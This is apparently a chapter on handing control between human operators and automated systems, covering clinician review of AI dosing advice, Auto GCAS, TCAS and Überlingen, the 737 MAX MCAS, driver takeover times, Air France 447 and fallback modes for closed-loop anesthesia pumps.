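If taking over carries a penalty of 2, a transfer to an alert operator, who intervenes with probability 0.8, is worthwhile when the benefit exceeds 2.5. For an inattentive operator, who intervenes with probability 0.2, the benefit must exceed 10. A request from the machine makes the transfer certain. If the request adds a penalty of 1, the transfer is worthwhile when the benefit exceeds 3, however inattentive the operator was. The less likely operators are to intervene by themselves, the more a designer gains from a machine that can detect its own poor performance and request a transfer.

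In a simulation of a small drone holding its altitude, this rule performed better than leaving either the human or the machine permanently in control. But Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated the probability of intervening to real operators. This probability is a single number, so it can't separate tired operators from those who are confidently wrong about the mode, and a louder request might help only the tired ones. Banik and Hovakimyan also assume the operator can control the system immediately after the transfer, which is doubtful for someone who has not been following the task.

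### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

The expected-loss rule treats the expert's skill as fixed, but many human factors researchers think it declines as the machine takes over more of the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may add to the operator's problems rather than eliminate them, particularly when designers leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

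Linda Onnasch and colleagues found evidence for such a trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance as long as it worked, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when it failed. These problems appeared mainly when the machine moved from analyzing information to choosing actions. Every arrangement in the blood pressure example goes past that point, because even a machine that only advises has chosen a dose.

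With a trade-off like this, the value of a higher level of automation would depend on how often failures happen. If it adds 1 unit of benefit per operation but makes each failure 50 units worse, it is worth having only if failures happen less than once in 50 operations.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. They concluded that laboratory results may not apply to complex work. Professionals know their plant well, work in crews and have other sources of information, so they may depend less on any one automated function than students do in the laboratory. Defenders of the trade-off answered that the study had not properly tested how people perform when automation fails.

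The two sides also disagree about what a failure is. In a typical laboratory task, an aid that has been right many times suddenly gives a wrong answer. At San Francisco, the autothrottle worked as designed and the crew misunderstood it. A result about one kind of failure may not hold for the other.

There is more laboratory evidence, but the simulator's operators and tasks are closer to those in an operating room. It seems reasonable to expect some trade-off when a clinician has no other reason to follow the patient, and a smaller one when other tasks keep them informed.

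### Does approval stop bad advice?

Requiring approval protects patients only if experts reject bad advice and accept good advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 intensive care physicians at Imperial College London. Each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw the recommendation of a supposed AI system and chose again. To test the veto, the study also asked them whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

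The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each physician received six, including two that the researchers had made dangerously high or low. Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92 percent if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior opinion, but a senior colleague takes time to arrive and might not reject the advice.

The physicians also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. This did little harm in the simulation, because they could prescribe their own dose. In the blood pressure example, mistaken vetoes at that rate would do far more harm than they prevented by stopping needless doses. If unsafe advice were rare, an even larger share of the vetoes would be mistaken. For example, if 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians with the same veto rates would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and 287 of the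 safe ones. In practice, they would probably become less suspicious after a long run of good advice and stop fewer of both.

The nurse then tried to persuade each physician to change their mind about one of the unsafe recommendations. Two physicians, both junior, agreed to allow a dose they had first stopped.

The AI's explanations did not seem to be what alerted physicians to unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues report that the 19 physicians whose eye movements they could record looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but not clearly more often at the four explanations on it. The sample was too small to rule out a difference. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could hardly have helped physicians tell which it was. Festor and colleagues also found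 that physicians did not look back at the monitor or the chart more often after seeing unsafe advice.

These results are probably close to the best that approval can achieve, because the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme and the physicians knew that nobody had tested the system on new patients. Experts did much worse in a study of 27 radiologists described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, and the first ten suggestions were all correct. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced.

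People may accept advice even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, the participants were mostly nurses. They reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The study contrasts this result with one from 2025, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. How well human approval works evidently depends on the task and on people's confidence in their own judgment.

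Some of the errors that look like deference to a machine would have happened anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another 2026 study, recorded what the AI would have suggested even when physicians could not see it. Physicians' diagnoses matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) when it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), but the matches with hidden suggestions show that cases that mislead the machine often mislead the physician too. A second opinion from a human therefore catches fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

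By contrast, in a simpler task where people judged whether a pattern had more dark or light cells, the errors came almost entirely from the advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants with AI help got 32 to 35 percent of items wrong when the advice was incorrect, while unaided participants got 4 percent of the same items wrong.

None of these tests shows what happens when an expert has seconds to decide. The physicians in the eye-tracking study took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, more than 30 times as long as the 10-second veto in the example. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it.

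## Machines that act without asking

An operator who has two seconds to respond, or who has fainted, can't usefully approve a machine's decision. Designers have therefore let some machines act without waiting for approval, including a system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground, one that adjusted the pitch trim of the Boeing 737 MAX, and one that sedated patients. The collision-avoidance system on airliners goes only partway, choosing the maneuver but usually leaving the pilot to fly it. None of the four was built with machine learning.

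### Pulling up at the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. It continually calculates whether the aircraft could still escape by rolling its wings level and pulling up hard. Symbols on the pilot's display converge as the last chance for that maneuver approaches. Just before it becomes impossible, the system performs the maneuver, then returns control to the pilot once the path ahead is clear. Defence Blog explains that the pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

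According to Air Combat Command, which runs US Air Force fighter units, one design rule for Auto GCAS is that it should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so an earlier trigger would interrupt normal flying.

Waiting also makes the alarm more reliable. An alert pilot would usually have pulled up already, so one who hasn't is probably unconscious, disoriented or absorbed in something else. A larger share of alarms are therefore true, and the pilot is unlikely to react in time. Under the expected-loss rule, both facts favor letting the machine act. However, waiting leaves little margin for error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

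*Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived because Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. Flying into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in September 2014, too late to save two F-16 pilots who died in ground collisions that November and December (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

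The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because the company counted later. To count a save, someone must judge that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive and harder when the pilot might still have pulled up. The laboratory expects the system to prevent 98 percent of deaths from such crashes. To test that forecast, the Air Force would have to count the crashes of equipped aircraft as well as the saves.

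Nhut Ho, Joseph Lyons and other researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about the system after it entered service. Stories of the system saving pilots increased their trust in it, while the possibility of needless pull-ups reduced it. The rule against needless interventions therefore also matters for safety, because a pilot who distrusts the system may override it when it is right.

### Two aircraft, two orders

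Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one is closest. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest point, and at about 35 seconds it can order a climb or a descent, called a resolution advisory (RA). If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend."

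This coordination makes each order depend on the other crew. A descent is the right escape only if the other aircraft doesn't descend too.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft alone. The times in the table come from the official German account, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

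| Seconds before collision | What TCAS announced | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic" in both cockpits | The controller had been attending to a third aircraft |
| 43 | – | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | "Climb" to the Tupolev, "descend" to the Boeing | The Tupolev's crew began to descend |
| 34 | – | The Boeing's captain began to descend |
| 33 | – | A Tupolev copilot pointed out the order to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down |
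| 29 | – | The controller repeated his instruction |
| 22 | "Increase descent" to the Boeing | The Boeing's captain descended faster |
| 13 | – | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller did not notice |
| 8 | "Increase climb" to the Tupolev | The Tupolev kept descending |

All 71 people died. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

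The Tupolev's crew had conflicting guidance about whether to obey the controller or TCAS. Their manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool for avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited maneuvers opposite to a TCAS order. The manufacturer described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. The manual for the Boeing's crew was clear that they should follow the TCAS order. The Tupolev's crew had also never practiced with TCAS in a simulator, because their airline's simulators lacked it.

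The controller did not know that his radar system had stopped giving visual warnings of conflicts between aircraft. Technicians had put it into a reduced mode for maintenance, and nothing on his screen showed that the warning was missing. An audible warning went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. A German controller who had seen the conflict on his own screen tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

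The controller also had no way of knowing when TCAS had taken over the decision unless a pilot told him. His second instruction to descend would have made sense if he had still been the only one directing the aircraft, but by then TCAS had been directing both crews for seven seconds. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the TCAS order came, because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, and the crew did not report the order by radio until 23 seconds later.

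A similar conflict had nearly caused a disaster over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend, and its crew kept descending when TCAS ordered a climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had ordered. The crews could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision, but an abrupt maneuver seriously injured nine people on the 747.

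### Whose order wins

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets global aviation rules, strengthened its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must follow a TCAS order and must never maneuver the opposite way. The current procedures, as given in EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), require pilots to obey the order even when a controller says otherwise, unless that would endanger the aircraft. Stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over TCAS.

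The rule also divides authority between the cockpit and the control room. A pilot who deviates from a clearance reports "TCAS RA," and the controller must then stop trying to change the flight path. When TCAS announces "clear of conflict," the crew returns to the last clearance and tells the controller, who resumes responsibility. Some countries also send TCAS orders to the controller's screen automatically, but delays of up to several seconds mean the screen can show an order that has already changed.

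Many pilots still don't follow the orders correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 orders in radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Pilots followed 38 to 55 percent of them correctly, depending on how and when the researchers judged the response. For orders to climb or descend, the share never exceeded 33 percent.

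The 38 percent figure understates how often pilots responded correctly. It is based on the vertical speed eight seconds after the order, but a pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required speed, for a total of 8.1 seconds. Under a method that allowed for this delay, 55 percent of responses were correct and another 31 percent were in the right direction but too weak. In about 5 percent of responses to climb and descend orders, the aircraft went the opposite way, as the Tupolev did.

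The radar data can't show why pilots respond badly. They may doubt the orders. Most orders come as an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude, when TCAS has no information that the aircraft is about to level off, and pilots often consider these orders unnecessary. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) suggests how such doubts might affect behavior. In its experiment, 68 people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to missing threats or to false alarms. Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts, but participants acted on fewer alarms when the aid was prone to false alarms, and relied less on the absence of an alarm when it was prone to misses. The aid only gave advice, so the result applies better to TCAS, which needs a pilot to act, than to Auto GCAS.

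Crews can also lose TCAS protection through a mode error. In one TCAS mode, the system announces traffic but never orders a maneuver. The traffic display still shows other aircraft, so nothing looks obviously wrong. Michalski and Drozdowski found TCAS in this mode on 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6 percent) over 14 days, and think most of the crews had selected it by mistake.

Airbus now lets the autopilot fly the maneuver ordered by the collision-avoidance system. Airbus says crews sometimes respond too weakly or too strongly, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* gives the same reason for the change. After the first traffic alert, the pilot calls "TCAS blue" to confirm that the new mode is ready. If an order follows, the autopilot starts the maneuver within five seconds and later returns to the selected altitude. The autopilot changes mode without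 a command from the crew, but at high altitude they typically have about 13 seconds' notice. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, notes that pilots can still fly the maneuver by hand.

About a third of A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function in September 2021. It would probably not have saved the Tupolev, whose crew switched off the autopilot's control of climb and descent to follow the controller just as the TCAS order arrived. Automating the response helps crews who would respond slowly or clumsily, but crews can still disconnect it if they believe someone else has authority.

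### The 737 MAX

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer on the tail. In its original form, it acted when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, provided the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. No light or sound alerted the pilots when MCAS was acting, and their manual did not explain it.

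Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still read high, the system started again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it for good, they had to cut off the electric trim with two other switches. Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly countered it, but the crew lost control soon after he handed the aircraft to the first officer. A day earlier, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutoff switches and landed safely. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used those switches, but their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel far enough. They apparently switched the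 electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it within about four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to do so in a 2012 simulator session.

In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested its assumption about how fast pilots would respond in simulations that reproduced the trim movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of these was the real problem while the nose kept dropping. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts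 a failure would produce when they assume how fast pilots will respond.

The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. It now compares two sensors and switches itself off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for MCAS failures in a simulator. A US law passed that December requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move an aircraft's flight controls without a command from the crew.

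### Sedasys

Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, delivered propofol to healthy adults during examinations of the digestive tract. The FDA approved it in 2013. The machine monitored blood oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and checked whether patients were responsive by prompting them through an earpiece to squeeze a handset.

If a patient's oxygen fell or breathing slowed too much, Sedasys sounded an alarm, reduced or stopped the propofol, increased the oxygen supply and prompted the patient to take a deep breath. The clinician chose the propofol rate and could stop the drug at any time, and Sedasys could not raise the rate on its own. If the patient still didn't breathe, the staff had to open the airway themselves.

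In the main trial, which had 1,000 patients, drops in blood oxygen were smaller and shorter with Sedasys than with ordinary sedation. But the comparison group received different drugs, so the trial can't separate the effect of the automation from that of propofol.

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because of poor sales, not because of a safety problem. Many anesthesiologists had opposed it. Its approval covered only light to moderate sedation in healthy patients and required an anesthesia professional to be immediately available, which probably reduced the savings for hospitals.

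### Authority in one direction only

Limiting a machine to one kind of action can make its mistakes less dangerous, but only if that action is fairly safe when it isn't needed.

| System | What it can do alone | If it acts without need |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Roll level and pull up | The aircraft climbs and the pilot's maneuver is interrupted |
| Airbus autopilot with TCAS | Fly the ordered climb or descent | The aircraft leaves its assigned altitude, usually by a few hundred feet |
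| Original MCAS | Push the nose down, repeatedly | The aircraft heads for the ground |
| Sedasys | Reduce or stop propofol | The patient may wake or move |

MCAS could only push the nose down, which is the dangerous direction near the ground. Boeing limited how far each activation could move the stabilizer, but the system could activate repeatedly, so the movements added up.

The safe direction for an automatic dose change depends on the patient as well as the machine. A lightly sedated patient who gets too little propofol can complain, but a patient under general anesthesia who has also received a muscle relaxant might be left awake and unable to move if a pump cut the dose needlessly. With a drug that supports blood pressure, neither raising nor lowering the dose is reliably safe.

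Auto GCAS and the Airbus function share other features besides a tolerable error. Pilots know the systems exist, get some warning before the systems act and can override them. Both systems also finish the maneuver and return to normal flight. The original MCAS gave no such warning, and the usual way of countering it worked only for a few seconds. It also relied on pilots to catch its errors within seconds. A machine that acts because people may be too slow needs its own protection against a false reading. This comparison covers only a few systems that differ in many other ways, so it can't show which feature matters most.

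The Überlingen collision shows that designing one machine well isn't enough when someone else can also give orders. TCAS worked as intended in both aircraft, but the people involved had not all learned the same rule about when its instructions should override the controller's.

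## Handing control back to the operator

Auto GCAS returns control of an F-16 to the pilot only once the path ahead is clear. Many other automated systems hand back control when conditions become too difficult for them, so the operator takes over at a bad moment. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a paper on drivers' readiness to take over, describes a takeover as a process rather than an instant. The table divides that process into five steps.

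| Step | Driver whose car has reached its limits | Anesthesiologist whose pump has gone into HOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears a request to take over | Sees that the index has disappeared |
| Work out the state | Looks for the hazard and checks speed, lane and traffic | Finds out what failed, what rate the pump is giving and how deeply the patient is anesthetized |
| Decide | Chooses to brake or steer | Chooses to fix the electrode or to set the dose by hand |
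| Act | Presses the pedal or turns the wheel | Presses the electrode back on, or selects MANUAL and sets a rate |
| Stabilize | Brings the car to a steady speed in a clear lane | Checks over several minutes that the patient responds as expected |

### How long drivers take

Most measurements come from research on automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. These times therefore cover the first four steps but not the last.

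Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take back control, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and so had little reason to hurry.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
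| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel, so a long takeover time can mean the driver is being careful.

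A short takeover time can be a sign of trouble. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025) reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Like the earlier review by Zhang and colleagues, theirs found that drivers take longer when they have more time. But it found faster takeovers in heavy traffic and slower ones after urgent requests, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found, so the effects of both factors remain uncertain.

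Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times had the usual shape, with a long tail of slow responses, about 8 percent of such drivers would need more than 7 seconds, a time budget that researchers often use. That takeover was not urgent, so some of them could probably have been quicker. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that published averages leave out participants who never responded.

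### A foot on the brake

Researchers disagree about when a driver has taken over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that some count the takeover as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. The time drivers take to get their hands on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. It is therefore a poor guide to whether they understand the situation.

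Even a deliberate input only starts the process of regaining control. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. About two-thirds of the recordings involved manufacturers' systems, and the rest openpilot, an add-on system that uses a learned driving model.

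Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. They measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. The median time until the car stopped closing in, or regained its earlier margin, was about 2.1 seconds. About a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

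Physics explains part of the delay. While the car is closing in, the time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + gap × braking / closing speed²

in seconds per second, where braking is how quickly the closing speed is falling. Suppose the gap is 30 meters and the closing speed is 10 meters per second, which makes the time to collision 3 seconds. If the driver starts braking at 2 meters per second squared, the rate is −1 + 30 × 2 / 100 = −0.4, so the margin keeps shrinking. It falls to 2.2 seconds before it begins to recover, nearly three seconds after the driver pressed the pedal. Yet the braking is hard enough to prevent a collision.

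The margin can shrink after a takeover even when the driver responds well, so a designer who allows only enough time for the first press of the pedal has allowed too little.

### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues propose calculating the time budget as the expected takeover time plus a buffer. They compared the takeover times in ten experiments with the budgets the researchers recommended afterward. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. More than two-thirds of the recommended time comes after the driver's first input.

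The total depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the ten experiments, they recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one, so testing longer budgets might have produced a higher total. A budget can probably also be too long. Liang and colleagues conclude that very early requests can backfire because drivers may mistake them for false alarms.

One proposal is a time budget that adapts to the driver, using cameras and sensors on the wheel and pedals to predict how long a takeover will take. But a car can lengthen the budget only for limits it detects in advance, such as the end of a mapped road, and not after a sudden failure.

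### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying. The autopilot, a classical controller, disconnected with a loud warning when the airspeed readings became inconsistent. One copilot said "I have the controls" almost immediately, which was a fast takeover by the standards of driving research. The aircraft crashed less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

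| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The copilot took control and soon began raising the nose |
| 5 | A stall warning sounded briefly |
| 11 | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The airspeed on the left display became correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning began to sound continuously, and the copilot added full power but kept raising the nose |
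| 97 | The captain returned, with the aircraft stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 263 | The aircraft hit the sea |

The warning made it clear that someone had to fly the aircraft, but the crew had to work out why, because they got no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable. The central display listed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. French investigators thought this could have made flying too fast seem the greater danger. The copilots had to recognize the problem themselves to find the right procedure, and neither called for it.

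The flight computers normally keep an A330 from stalling, whatever the pilot does with the stick. Without reliable airspeed, they had also switched to "alternate law," which lacks that protection and changes how the aircraft responds when the pilot rolls it. The second copilot read the new mode aloud, but the copilot flying may not have realized what it meant. He may still have believed that the aircraft couldn't stall, which would have made the stall warning seem false.

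A second mode change probably made matters worse. The flight director's guidance bars had disappeared and then returned in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither copilot mentioned the change. The investigators considered it likely that the copilot flying the aircraft followed the bars, which would have led him to keep the nose up when he needed to lower it.

The crew had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. During that time, the second copilot noticed the loss of airspeed, the mode change and the unwanted climb, and asked his colleague to descend. He had most of the facts he needed, but the two never combined them into a shared explanation or plan. When the continuous warning began, lowering the nose could still have saved the aircraft. Within a minute of the disconnection, though, the aircraft had left the conditions in which it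 could fly normally, and the correction needed grew with every second.

Some of the two pilots' mistakes were common. Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to carry out the emergency maneuver, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. The investigators could only suggest reasons for the persistent nose-up commands, including stress and an earlier wish to climb above the clouds. In their safety case, the designers had assumed that pilots would recognize an approaching stall and respond within a few seconds, although most pilots almost never encounter one after their initial training.

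### From drivers to pilots and clinicians

The average driver's 2.72 seconds is a poor estimate of how long a pilot or clinician needs. A driver can often see the problem through the windshield and usually chooses between braking and steering. The Air France copilot took the controls about as quickly as any driver, but the crew struggled to work out what had happened. The 737 MAX crews also had to work out which of several alerts mattered.

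When the pump goes into HOLD, the anesthesiologist may be across the room and has to infer the patient's state from several monitors, which adds to the time needed to take over. But a patient's state changes more slowly than a car's, so the anesthesiologist often has more time to respond. The closed-loop anesthesia trials did not measure how quickly staff responded.

The patterns in the driving studies are more likely to apply in other settings than the exact takeover times. Drivers take over more slowly when they have to put something down first, and an anesthesiologist holding a mask over a patient's face presumably faces a similar delay. Most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested the same people several times, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover. A clinician may not see a real sensor failure for months, so times from repeated simulator trials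 are likely to underestimate the delay.

### What a loop can do without its signal

Until a person takes over, a pump that has lost its brain-activity signal can hold the last dose (as the imaginary pump does), switch to a preset dose, or stop.

| Fallback | Reasonable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last dose | The dose had been steady | The controller was making a large correction, or false readings had already distorted the dose |
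| Give a preset dose | The patient's needs are close to the preset | The patient is unusually sensitive or resistant to the drug, or their needs have changed |
| Stop | The patient can do without the drug until someone arrives | The patient depends on the drug |

Suppose the pump has averaged 40 milliliters of propofol per hour but raises the rate to 60 when the surgeon cuts. If the electrode comes loose at that moment, the patient will keep getting 60, which over an hour is an extra 20 milliliters, or 200 milligrams at the usual concentration. If the electrode instead comes loose just after the controller has cut the rate to zero because the index was too low, holding that rate would leave the patient without the drug, and the patient could wake up.

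A preset dose avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the controller's last command. The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices gives it as an example of what a pump could do when a sensor disconnects. But a preset that suits an average adult could be too much for a frail 85-year-old. A designer could instead use the patient's average rate over the previous ten minutes, which would smooth out a brief correction but would still be wrong if the surgery had just become more painful.

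Stopping the infusion made sense for Sedasys because its lightly sedated patients could breathe for themselves. It would be a poor choice for a patient who needs norepinephrine to maintain blood pressure, because restarting the drug after the pressure fell would take minutes to work.

These fallbacks give the operator time to take over, but none of them responds to the patient's condition. How much time they give depends on the drug, the patient and what happens next in the operation.

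### Windup when control changes hands

Handing control back to the machine can be dangerous too. A PID controller's integral term can keep accumulating error while a person is setting the dose, which is another cause of windup.

Suppose the pump's integral term adds 0.01 milliliters per hour for every point-second, meaning one second with the index one point above target. The target is 50, the index is 70 and the pump is giving 40 milliliters per hour, of which 36 come from the integral term and 4 from the proportional term. The anesthesiologist switches to MANUAL, leaves the infusion at 40 and injects an extra dose with a syringe. For the next 60 seconds, the drug has not yet taken effect and the index stays at 70. If the integral term keeps running, it grows by

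0.01 × 20 points × 60 seconds = 12 milliliters per hour

When the anesthesiologist presses AUTO, the rate jumps from 40 to 52, just as the injected dose begins to work. No change in the patient explains the jump.

The standard cure is to stop the integral term from accumulating in MANUAL and, on the return to AUTO, to set it so that the first automatic rate equals the last manual one:

integral term = manual rate − proportional term − derivative term

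Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The table shows why pausing the integral term is not enough if the anesthesiologist has changed the infusion rate.

| What the integral term does in MANUAL | First AUTO rate after a manual rate of 40 | First AUTO rate after a manual rate of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running | 52 | 52 |
| Pauses | 40 | 40 |
| Pauses, then resets to match the manual rate | 40 | 46 |

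The same precaution is necessary in HOLD. If the software kept using the last reading of 70 and adding up the error, ten minutes without a signal would add 120 milliliters per hour to the rate when AUTO resumed.

Even after a smooth transfer, the controller has no record of the dose injected by hand. With the index still at 70, it would start raising the infusion rate by 12 milliliters per hour every minute, although the injected dose might already be enough. The FDA therefore recommends that a device returning to automatic mode prompt the user to enter what they gave by hand, so that it can stay within its safety limits.

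### What regulators ask for

In its guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers design and test the change between automatic and manual control. It refers them to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers. The 2020 edition has clauses on usability, alarms, fallback modes and data logging. Manufacturers can follow the standard or use an equivalent method.

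Under the guidance's entrance criteria, the device should have enough information about the patient before automatic control starts. Under its exit criteria, the device should give the user the information needed to manage the patient safely when automatic control ends. The user should be able to see which mode is active, when it changes and why. After a sensor fails, for instance, the display should give the reason, the amount of drug already delivered, the recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. The device should also indicate when it is nearing its limits, such as when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

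For fallback modes that rely on a person, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, without giving a figure in seconds. That makes sense because the time available varies widely between drugs and patients. The fallback mode must not interfere with someone trying to take over.

The imaginary pump falls well short of these recommendations because it shows RUNNING in both AUTO and HOLD, and doesn't show why the mode changed or that someone has to press resume.

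Manufacturers also need evidence that relying on the user works. The FDA recommends that they verify that users can respond to a fallback and perform the expected tasks, and validate that users understand how the device enters and leaves each mode. During clinical studies, manufacturers should record what users do when faults occur. The device should log mode changes and clinicians' interventions. These logs would supply some of the data missing from the anesthesia trials.

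Such evidence is more convincing when more people are tested. If 30 anesthesiologists each faced one sensor failure in a simulator and all took over in time, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent. They would also probably be expecting something to go wrong.

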